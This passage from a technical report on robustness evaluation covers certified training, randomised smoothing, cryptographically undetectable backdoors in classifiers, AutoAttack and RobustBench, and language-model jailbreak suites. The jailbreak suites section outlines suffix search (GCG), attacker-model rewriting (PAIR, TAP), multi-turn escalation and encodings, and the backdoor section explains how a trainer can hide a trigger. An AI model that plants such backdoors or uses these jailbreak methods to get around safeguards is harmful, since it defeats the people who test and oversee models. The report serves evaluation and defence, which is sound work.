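| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1 step of 255 | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

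These networks can be certified because of how they were trained. In certified training, the developer includes a verifier's bounds in the loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. De Palma's loss combines interval bounds with the results of an attack, and also rewards the network for matching the internal features of a second network, its teacher, which was trained with ordinary adversarial training.

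Getting the proof means giving up a lot of accuracy. At 8 steps, De Palma's certified network scores more than 38 points lower on clean pictures than the hardened WideResNet-28-10 from the first section, and more than 27 points lower under AutoAttack, though the WideResNet is larger and had extra training data.

Verifiers can prove little about the robustness of a network that has had only adversarial training. At 2 steps, De Palma's teacher had a robust accuracy of 73.26% under AutoAttack, higher than that of the certified network trained from it. Yet the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test pictures, and at 8 steps it certified none. The teacher may be nearly as robust as its attack score suggests or much less robust, and the verifier cannot determine which. A buyer who wants a certificate therefore needs a model trained for certification.

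### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for much larger networks because it treats the network as a black box. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input shorter than R, measured as a straight-line distance, can alter the output:

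> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast the result of the vote can change, which holds regardless of the network's internals. When an attacker moves the input, the distribution of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new distributions still largely overlap. A move of length r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most r/σ each. The runner-up can tie only when these two changes close the gap between the two values, and solving for r gives R.

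Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use the simpler form R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which sets p_B to 1 − p_A. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so they estimate a lower limit from 10,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, this limit is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. For σ = 0.25 the cap is about 0.8, and a CIFAR-10 classifier smoothed at that level had a certified accuracy of 35.30% at radius 0.75 and zero at radius 1.

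More noise raises the cap but makes pictures harder to recognise. For ImageNet, Sun and colleagues used a classifier with 305 million parameters behind a 552-million-parameter model that first removes some of the noise:

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
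| Chosen for each picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The last row shows their own method, which uses a second smoothed network to pick the noise level. It beat an earlier method of the same kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but the plain classifier with σ = 0.5 beat both over that range.

These radii are small when an attacker may change every pixel, so smoothing is better suited to attacks whose total change is limited. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a total change of length 1.74. At radius 1.75, no classifier in Sun and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison had a certified accuracy above 8.83%. De Palma's method has a certified accuracy of 35.05% against an attacker who may change every value by up to 8/255.

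A smoothing certificate covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, so the buyer has to keep using the noisy vote after deployment, which adds computation to every prediction. Certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took about 14 seconds on a single graphics card.

### Why certificates do not cover reworded requests

A certificate of either kind covers all inputs within a numerical distance of a given input. This distance is a good way to describe slight changes to a photograph, but someone who jailbreaks a language model may rephrase the request, translate it or surround it with a story. The new text can have a different length and share no words with the original, so a proof about tiny changes to the numbers that represent the original does not apply to it.

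The 2025 contest included one attempt to deal with rewording, a set of tasks called safeNLP. Its developers took sentences, such as questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated variants of each by changing characters, words or the whole sentence. A separate language model converted every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the developers drew the smallest box containing all the variants of one sentence. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

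Such a proof covers infinitely many points but not every rewording, because a variant the developers did not generate may fall outside the box. It also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers. The verified classifier has about 4,000 parameters and chooses between two labels, so the verifier has a precise property to prove. For a chatbot, someone would first have to define "gives real help with a dangerous task" as a formula over all possible answers.

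### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Verification gives useful answers when training has made a network easy to verify, but a dishonest trainer can make one that is hard to verify. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the bank's classifier approves it.

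Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one that the normal training algorithm would have produced. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the classifier. They define two versions, which differ in what the tester sees:

- Under black-box undetectability, the tester can choose inputs and see the outputs, but cannot look inside the model.
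- Under white-box undetectability, the tester also has the architecture and all the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) stresses that the training data is included too.

The black-box construction uses a digital signature scheme. Only the holder of a secret key can compute a valid signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The trainer treats each input as a message followed by a space for a signature, and adds a signature checker to the classifier. For ordinary inputs, the check fails and the original classifier determines the output. To use the backdoor, the trainer writes a valid signature into the space, and the checker overrides the output.

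This backdoor can be planted in any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes they exist. Even a tester who sees the weights cannot find an input on which the backdoored and original models disagree, because that would require forging a digital signature. But the tester might notice the signature checker, so Goldwasser and colleagues claim only that the backdoor is undetectable to someone who can query the model but not inspect it.

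The white-box construction hides the backdoor in random numbers. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm draws the first layer's weights g_i and offsets b_i at random, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights w_i. The classifier's answer is the sign of

> the sum over i of w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm faithfully on the correct data but draws the first layer from a rigged distribution. Adding a secret vector s to the input shifts each term g_i·x by g_i·s. The rigged weights make this shift close to a half-integer for every i, which moves each cosine's phase by about half a cycle and reverses its sign. The sum of the cosines then changes sign, and so does the model's answer.

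The rigged weights look like ordinary random ones to a tester who doesn't know s. The proof assumes that it is hard to tell bell-curve noise from noise with a hidden periodic pattern along one direction, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A fast way to solve it would also solve lattice problems that newer encryption methods rely on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random weights, assuming instead that sparse principal component analysis is hard.

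Anyone who sees one input before and after the alteration can subtract the two, recover s and use the white-box backdoor on any other input. The signature version does not have this weakness.

### What the theorem implies for tests

Suppose a training algorithm always produces classifiers without adversarial examples, and someone finds an undetectable backdoor for it. The backdoored classifier has an adversarial example next to every input. An efficient test that passed the robust classifier and failed the backdoored one would distinguish the two, which contradicts undetectability. So no efficient test can certify that a classifier from this algorithm is robust. For testers without access to the weights, the signature construction extends this limit to every training algorithm.

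The theorem is compatible with the certificates described above. A sound verifier never certifies an input that the backdoor can flip, so if it often certified inputs on honest models, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones. When a training algorithm allows a white-box undetectable backdoor, efficient sound verifiers must therefore almost always fail on its honest models too. De Palma's certified networks are different because a backdoor that could flip every picture within the permitted change would reduce their certified accuracy to zero, and a buyer could see that by running the verifier.

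Attack suites are also efficient tests, so they cannot find these backdoors. A suite will measure practically the same robust accuracy on a model with the white-box backdoor as on an honestly trained model. On a model with the signature backdoor, every failure the suite finds also occurs in the original model. The trainer, who has the key, can still make the model fail on any input. Balappanawar and colleagues' gradient attack usually identified the backdoored model in each pair, but those backdoors had no cryptographic protection.

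The result concerns a trainer who plants a weakness on purpose, so it gives a developer who controls the whole training process no reason to distrust its own attack tests. A buyer of a finished model has less assurance, because someone else trained it. The white-box proofs also cover only particular training algorithms. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that they require a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas nobody can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights. Practical networks usually go through many rounds of gradient descent after random initialization, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box backdoor could survive this.

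*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) later extended the attack, in theory, to larger models, using the same definitions. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, this line of work can apply to arbitrary neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling a program so that its code reveals little about how it works. That technique still requires too much computation for practical use.

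### Verified training and neutralising a backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues propose requiring the trainer to prove that it trained the model honestly. Cryptographic protocols let one party convince another that it ran a given computation correctly, with far less work for the second party than repeating the computation. For the white-box backdoor, a proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data isn't enough, because the backdoor is planted through the random numbers used in training. Either the buyer has to supply these numbers, the trainer has to prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, have to generate them jointly.

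Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training itself. The proof also helps only a buyer who knows exactly which algorithm to run and is just renting the computing power. A buyer who relies on the company's expertise to design the training has no agreed procedure to check the work against.

A buyer might instead train the delivered model a little further, hoping to disable any backdoor without finding out whether one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can prevent this. The trainer can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but changing any single weight does not affect its output. The gradient of any loss is then zero, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged.

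Randomised smoothing offers more protection because its certificate holds for any network, even one built by a malicious trainer. The noise overwrites the exact pattern that a signature checker needs, and averaging over many noisy copies prevents a small change to the input from having a large effect on the output. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee that needs only a constant number of queries to the model per input. Their proof that the smoothed model also stays accurate assumes that the correct answers vary smoothly, though a buyer can check accuracy on test data.

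Smoothing protects only against changes within the smoothing radius. A trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, or use error-correcting codes so that the signature survives the noise. The buyer can add more noise, but enough to remove the backdoor may also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

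## Standard attack suites for image classifiers

Formal verifiers can prove little about the robustness of a classifier that has had only adversarial training, so testers attack it instead, usually with AutoAttack. They then compare its accuracy under attack with the scores on the RobustBench leaderboard.

### How an attack searches for a damaging change

The tester starts with a picture x that the classifier correctly labels y. The threat model allows any picture x′ within a distance ε of x, a set called a ball of radius ε. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to 17 settings, from 8 steps below the original to 8 steps above. The number of possible pictures has about 3,780 digits, which is too many to try, so the tester searches for the permitted picture x′ with the highest loss L. This is the inner maximum from adversarial training, with the weights now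 fixed. The tester wants to know whether the label can be changed, but the label changes too abruptly to guide the search. The loss rises gradually as the classifier becomes less sure of the correct label, and its gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value will increase it.

The fast gradient sign method, which Balappanawar and colleagues' auditors used, takes a single step:

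> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

The sign of the gradient is +1 or −1 for each input value, so every value moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so one large step can overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

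> new x′ = P(x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′)))

Here η is the step size. The projection P moves any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8 and η = 3, three upward steps take a colour value from 100 to 103, then 106, then 108 instead of 109.

The tester has to choose PGD's step size, number of iterations and number of restarts. Suppose the loss is highest when one colour value is 3 levels above its original value. The one-step attack jumps to 8 and misses the peak. PGD with a step size of 2 goes to 2, then alternates between 4 and 2 and never reaches 3. With a step size of 1 it gets there in three iterations, and with a step size of 0.01 it needs 300. The loss can also have several peaks, and a search usually climbs one near its starting point, so the tester restarts PGD from other random points in the ball. The picture counts as broken if any run succeeds.

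More iterations do not make up for a badly chosen step size. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss stopped rising after a few iterations except at very small step sizes, which did not give better results. Withstanding 1,000 iterations of PGD is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

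### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Badly tuned attacks can make models look robust, so Croce and Hein fixed every setting in advance and used the same settings for all models and datasets.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the ball of allowed perturbations. In a 100-iteration run, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the previous check and the step size did not change at that check. After halving, it restarts from the best image so far. The search therefore covers the ball broadly at first and concentrates on a promising region later.

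The two versions use different losses. One uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. This loss can fail simply because the classifier's scores are on a large scale. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the correct class a score of 5 and the others 3 and 1. The correct class then gets a probability of about 0.87. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves every predicted label unchanged, but the probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient to 0. PGD then has no direction to move in, although the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

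The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to avoid this problem:

> DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is the same value. The DLR is positive only when the classifier gets the image wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, one at a time. On one model, the untargeted DLR attack left a robust accuracy of 48.41%, and the targeted version lowered it to 35.93%.

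On average, changing the loss strengthened the attack more than setting the step size automatically. Across 43 models, mean robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under Auto-PGD with the same loss, and 48.53% under Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein kept the cross-entropy version partly because it works best on classifiers that use randomness.

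The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, whereas Auto-PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed distance. FAB estimates the boundary between the correct class and a wrong class and moves the image towards it. The image counts as broken if the change is no larger than ε. Both attacks use gradients, but FAB's different objective leads it to other adversarial examples. FAB was the most damaging single attack on five of the CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison.

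The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that move the classifier's scores toward a wrong answer. It stops after 5,000 queries per image. It is usually weaker than the other three, but it can still succeed when a model's gradients are useless.

These figures from Croce and Hein give the robust accuracy of five CIFAR-10 models under each attack run alone. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, or slightly less for two of the models.

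| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Modified softmax loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
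| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Any of the three gradient attacks would have given the first model a fair score. On each of the others, at least one attack greatly overestimated robustness. A tester who used only cross-entropy would have put the third model at 89.48%, although its robust accuracy is zero. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, and the attack without gradients did best. The DLR attack was the most dependable across the study, never more than 12 points behind the best single attack. The worst gaps for the other three were between 59 and 89 points.

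### Counting over several attacks

AutoAttack's score is a worst-case count because a picture counts as a failure if any one attack succeeds. Pictures the classifier gets wrong before any attack also count as failures, so if it gets 900 of 1,000 right, it starts with 100 failures. Croce and colleagues explain in the RobustBench paper that AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the pictures that have survived so far, which saves computing time.

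| Attack | Would break alone | Pictures it receives | Breaks | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 300 | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 340 | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| FAB | 330 | 540 | 8 | 532 |
| Square | 250 | 532 | 4 | 528 |

The robust accuracy is 528 out of 1,000, or 52.8%. The strongest attack alone would have given 56.0%, because it breaks 340 of the 900 pictures. The combined score is lower because the other attacks break some pictures that it misses. Changing the order of the attacks would change the middle columns but not the final count, provided each attack always gives the same result on the same picture.

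Averaging over the attacks would give a misleading score. Run separately, the four attacks leave accuracy at 60%, 56%, 57% and 65%, an average of 59.5%. If the tester added a fifth attack that never works, the average would rise to 65.6%, although the model had not changed. The worst-case count would stay at 52.8%. An extra attack can't raise this count, so adding a weak one only uses computing time. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported averages.

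When two tests of the same model under the same threat model give different robust accuracies, the lower one is the better estimate. A correctly run attack can miss adversarial examples, but it never produces false ones, because anyone can check an example by running the classifier on it.

Researchers also apply the worst-case count to attacks they choose themselves. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports an "ensemble accuracy" over the one-step attack, PGD with two different step counts, and an older margin-based attack. It also reports an AutoAttack score.

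### The first large re-test

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers that proposed defences, and robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but one case. Of the 49 models that did not use randomness, 13 scored more than 10 percentage points below their published figures, and 8 scored more than 30 points below. The largest drop was from 64.25% to zero, on a classifier of handwritten digits. In the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an unusually thorough test with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

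The comparison is not exact for every model. Some of the original papers reported results on only part of the test set, and when Croce and Hein could not get a model, they retrained it from the published code. These differences might explain a gap of one or two points, but not a gap of 30.

The re-test also changed which defences looked best. Among the CIFAR-10 models tested at 8 steps, the highest published robust accuracy was 68.7%, for adversarial interpolation training. AutoAttack lowered it to 36.45%, below the 44.04% of a 2018 model with ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein concluded that the most robust models were all variations or refinements of adversarial training. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

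### RobustBench

RobustBench began in 2020 as an extension of the AutoAttack leaderboard, adding downloadable models, rules about which defences may enter, and results from other attacks. Its maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They assume the attacker knows the whole model, and for each dataset they limit how much the attacker may change an image, so that its true label should stay the same. A separate ranking covers common corruptions, such as natural degradations of an image. No attacker chooses these, so the maintainers average the results over types and severities.

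Bunzel summarises the 186 defended models on the four attack leaderboards. The last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture.

| Pictures and permitted change | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points |
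| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

Robust accuracy is highest in the second row partly because its perturbation limit of 0.5 is less than a third of the 1.74 that results from changing every value by 8/255. The large loss on CIFAR-100 is partly due to inexact matches between architectures. The loss is 13.96 points among the ten models that Bunzel could match exactly.

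The maintainers exclude three kinds of defence because each can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust:

- Some classifiers have zero gradients, for instance because they round their inputs, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow.
- Some make random choices while classifying, so the gradient is noisy and the same picture can get different labels on different runs.
- Some solve an optimisation problem for every picture they classify, which makes gradients very expensive or impossible to compute.

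Testing such defences requires adaptive attacks built for each one, which nobody has standardised. Croce and Hein had to alter AutoAttack before they could test randomised classifiers. They averaged each gradient over 20 computations and left out FAB, whose adversarial examples lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a little randomness can undo them. RobustBench's maintainers acknowledge that some of the excluded defences improve robustness when they come with a proof, as randomised smoothing does. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if a reliable standard test appears. Until then, a buyer cannot look up a comparable score for a product that relies on randomness or on rounding its inputs.

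AutoAttack can also give inaccurate results for a model that satisfies the rules, so it flags results that may be unreliable. One warning sign is a black-box attack that does better than the white-box attacks despite having less information. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard has a column for the flag, but it is marked "Unknown" for about a third of the CIFAR-10 entries.

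As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard's top model in late 2020 had a clean accuracy of 91.10% and a robust accuracy of 65.87%. The current leaderboard has no models newer than 2024, which could mean that progress has slowed or that developers have stopped submitting models.

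The second-placed entry is the same network with an added component called MeanSparse. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but it ranks second because its score fell to 73.10% under a version of Auto-PGD that replaces MeanSparse's gradient with an approximation. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and names this entry the most robust model.

Some users are better served by a lower-ranked entry than by the leader. The eighth-place entry combines a hardened network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than that of the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at the bottom of the list, though the combined system is much larger.

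Small differences in procedure can affect a model's ranking when scores are close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack as too weak to matter for its models, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard, where only 0.23 points separate twelfth from thirteenth place. A developer who made the same changes could therefore appear to gain a place without improving the model.

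### Comparing attacks and widening the threat model

A program may implement a published attack poorly. Cinà, Rony and colleagues built AttackBench in 2024 to rank implementations of gradient-based attacks. They gave more than 100 implementations the same limit on model queries and measured how close each came to the best result found. Only a few did consistently well, and some had faults that kept them from finding better solutions or from running at all. A tester should therefore record both the attack's name and the software library it came from.

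A stronger attack than AutoAttack may already exist for a given model. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The paper introduces Auto-ART, an open-source tool meant to make testing faster and cover more kinds of changes to the input. The tool first screens a model with quick checks, including an index that compares how far apart the classes lie in the network's last internal layer with the spread within each class. It then attacks the model under several limits on the input changes and reports both the worst and average results.

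Talluri tried the tool on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained against small changes to every colour value. Their robust accuracy averaged over several kinds of change was 12.3 points lower than under the kind they were trained against, and under the worst kind it was 23.5 points lower. The abstract wrongly gives 23.5 points as the gap between the average and the worst case; that gap was 11.2 points. The models did worst when the limit applied to the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker change a few colour values a lot. The size of the drop depends on the budget for each kind of change, but the direction is consistent with an earlier benchmark that Talluri summarises, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case, those models did worse than random guessing.

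The evidence for the quick screening is weaker. Talluri reports that the index ranks the ten models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order. But the paper's table gives at least three of the models scores that RobustBench lists for other networks. For example, it gives a ResNeSt network 60.27%, while RobustBench lists 62.79%. The paper also gives two different GPU times for a full AutoAttack run, about 360 seconds in one place and 1,080 to 5,420 seconds in another. The main check for misleading gradients looks for large gradients, so on its own it would miss a classifier whose gradients have rounded to zero. Unless someone repeats the comparison with the correct scores, testers should use the index at most to decide which models to attack first.

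## Standard jailbreak suites for language models

A tester who attacks an image classifier searches a small ball of pictures around the original. A jailbreak search has no such boundary. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, define the task as follows:

> find P such that Judge(Model(P), G) = true

Here G is a harmful goal, and Model(P) is the model's answer to the prompt P, which may be any sequence of tokens of any length.

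A small change to a picture doesn't change its true label, but rewriting a request can change what it asks for, and the model can then answer without doing harm. The tester therefore has to judge what the answer means. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, add that failure depends on context, since an answer may be unsafe by leaking information or misusing a tool.

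Testers often have less access too, because many developers offer their leading models only through an interface that returns text. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude models this way. Franco abandoned one set of attacks on the newest model because of the cost.

### The four parts of a suite

A jailbreak suite consists of harmful requests, attack methods, a fixed configuration of the target model, and a judge. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) runs a test in three steps. The attack method turns each request into a set of test prompts, the target model answers them, and the judge scores each answer 1 if the model complied and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the average score.

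A request belongs in a suite only if a well-behaved model should refuse it whoever asks. When building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues dropped requests that many people make for good reasons, such as writing an encryption function, which both security developers and ransomware authors need. They also wanted many requests on which a model could help more than a search engine. One of them searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three sets, and found answers to 50% and 55% of those from two older sets but to none of those from HarmBench's "contextual" set, whose requests come with background material such as a profile of a particular person.

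For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) chose requests by how models respond to them. They sent about 12,000 prompts to 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two. For each of 11 kinds of harm, they took the 75 prompts that the most models had answered safely, and two reviewers picked 24 of these. Most models refuse the resulting 264 requests, so an attack has some resistance to overcome. But because the requests are not a random sample, a model's failure rate without an attack does not show how it handles harmful requests in general.

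The configuration includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the rule for choosing each token, the maximum length of an answer, and any safeguards. Mazeika and colleagues found that the maximum length alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% when the judge only looked for set phrases. Earlier papers had used different lengths, so their results were not comparable. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and makes the model always choose the most likely next token.

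### How the attacks search

| Family | What the attacker varies | Feedback | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | The ready-made wrapper around the request | None | End of the list |
| One-shot persuasion | The argument for complying | None | One rewrite |
| Suffix search | A string of tokens added to the request | The model's gradients | A set number of steps |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | The whole prompt | The model's last answer and a score | Success or a set number of rounds |
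| Multi-turn escalation | The next message in a conversation | The conversation so far | Success or a limit on turns |
| Resampling | The random choices behind each answer | The judge's verdict | Success or a limit on attempts |

The tester uses the same templates and encodings on every model. The tester might write the request in a cipher, split it into pieces or place it inside a role-play. Such attacks can succeed if safety training did not cover the altered form and the model is capable enough to decode it. Maple and colleagues warn that a low success rate for encodings may mean that a model did not understand the request. In one-shot persuasion, a second language model rewrites the request with an appeal to authority or a hypothetical setting, without seeing how the target responds.

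Suffix search is the closest relative of projected gradient descent, and it needs the model's weights. The best-known version is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The tester supplies a harmful request and a target string t, the opening words of an answer that complies. The search then looks for a prompt x that makes this opening likely, by minimising

> L = −log(probability that the model writes t after x)

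If the probability of the opening rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the loss falls from 6.9 to 0.7. Tokens can't be changed in small steps the way colour values can, so the attack uses gradients to choose promising replacements, tries them, and keeps the best. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card to run the attack for one test prompt on a model with 7 billion parameters. A model may start to comply and then refuse, so a low loss does not guarantee success, and the judge has to read the whole answer. A tester without access to a model's weights can run the search on an open model and try the result on the closed one.

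An attacker model can write jailbreak prompts using only the target's text responses. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), the attacker reads the target's refusal, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Franco allowed 12 rounds in each of eight parallel runs. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) develops several prompts at once and drops the weaker ones. Franco's version had three levels, kept up to four prompts at each and wrote three variants of every prompt it kept, for at most 12 new prompts per level. Franco used attacker models without safety training because an ordinary model might refuse to write the attacks. About half of TAP's successes against the two newer Claude models came at the first level, so a larger search might add little.

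Multi-turn escalation attacks, such as Crescendo, start with harmless questions and move towards the harmful goal, building each message on the model's earlier answers. Scoring each answer separately can miss the attack. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a post from the data company Scale AI, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) therefore score the whole conversation. If three partial answers add up to a working attack tool, they count the model as having supplied it.

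Resampling means sending the same request repeatedly, sometimes with small random changes, in the hope that the model eventually complies. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Under HarmBench's rule for choosing tokens, an identical prompt should always get the same answer, so the suite does not measure the risk from an attacker who resends a prompt to a product whose answers vary randomly.

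### Four suites and their judges

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) found that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Earlier judges counted many of the resulting poor answers as successes. The judge in the paper's suite, StrongREJECT, scores how much useful information an answer contains.

HarmBench counts an attack as successful if the model clearly tries to comply, even if the code it writes doesn't work, because Mazeika and colleagues want to measure safety training separately from skill. This rule suits a developer who wants to know whether refusal training withstood the attacks. StrongREJECT is better for estimating what an attacker would gain.

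For MLCommons, Maple and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on how much it helps someone carry out the act. For nine of the 11 kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. In those cases, an answer fails if it gives full instructions while condemning the act, or if it endorses the act without giving practical help.

| Suite | Requests | Attacks | Judge |
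|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510, of which 110 include an image | 18 methods | A language model trained as a judge, with a separate check for copied text |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless | Any method, with an archive of submitted prompts | Llama-3-70B with written instructions |
| StrongREJECT | Requests for specific harmful information | Chosen by the researcher | An automated score for refusal, specificity and convincingness |
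| MLCommons v1.0 | 264, in 11 kinds of harm | 12 undisclosed methods, 11 of them scored | Several language models scoring acceptance and practical help |

Chao and colleagues picked their judge by comparing the verdicts of six candidates with the majority verdict of three experts. Llama-3-70B matched the majority on 90.7% of 300 examples, while a rule that looked for set phrases matched it on 56.0%.

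The scores published with the 2024 suites are now mainly of historical interest. HarmBench compared 33 models, and the two with the lowest average ASR were Llama 2 chat models, which are now several generations old. The comparison showed that no attack worked well on every model and no model resisted every attack, which is still a good reason to run several families of attacks. HarmBench ranks models by their average ASR over the attacks, and MLCommons also pools its attacks, so neither score is a worst-case count like AutoAttack's.

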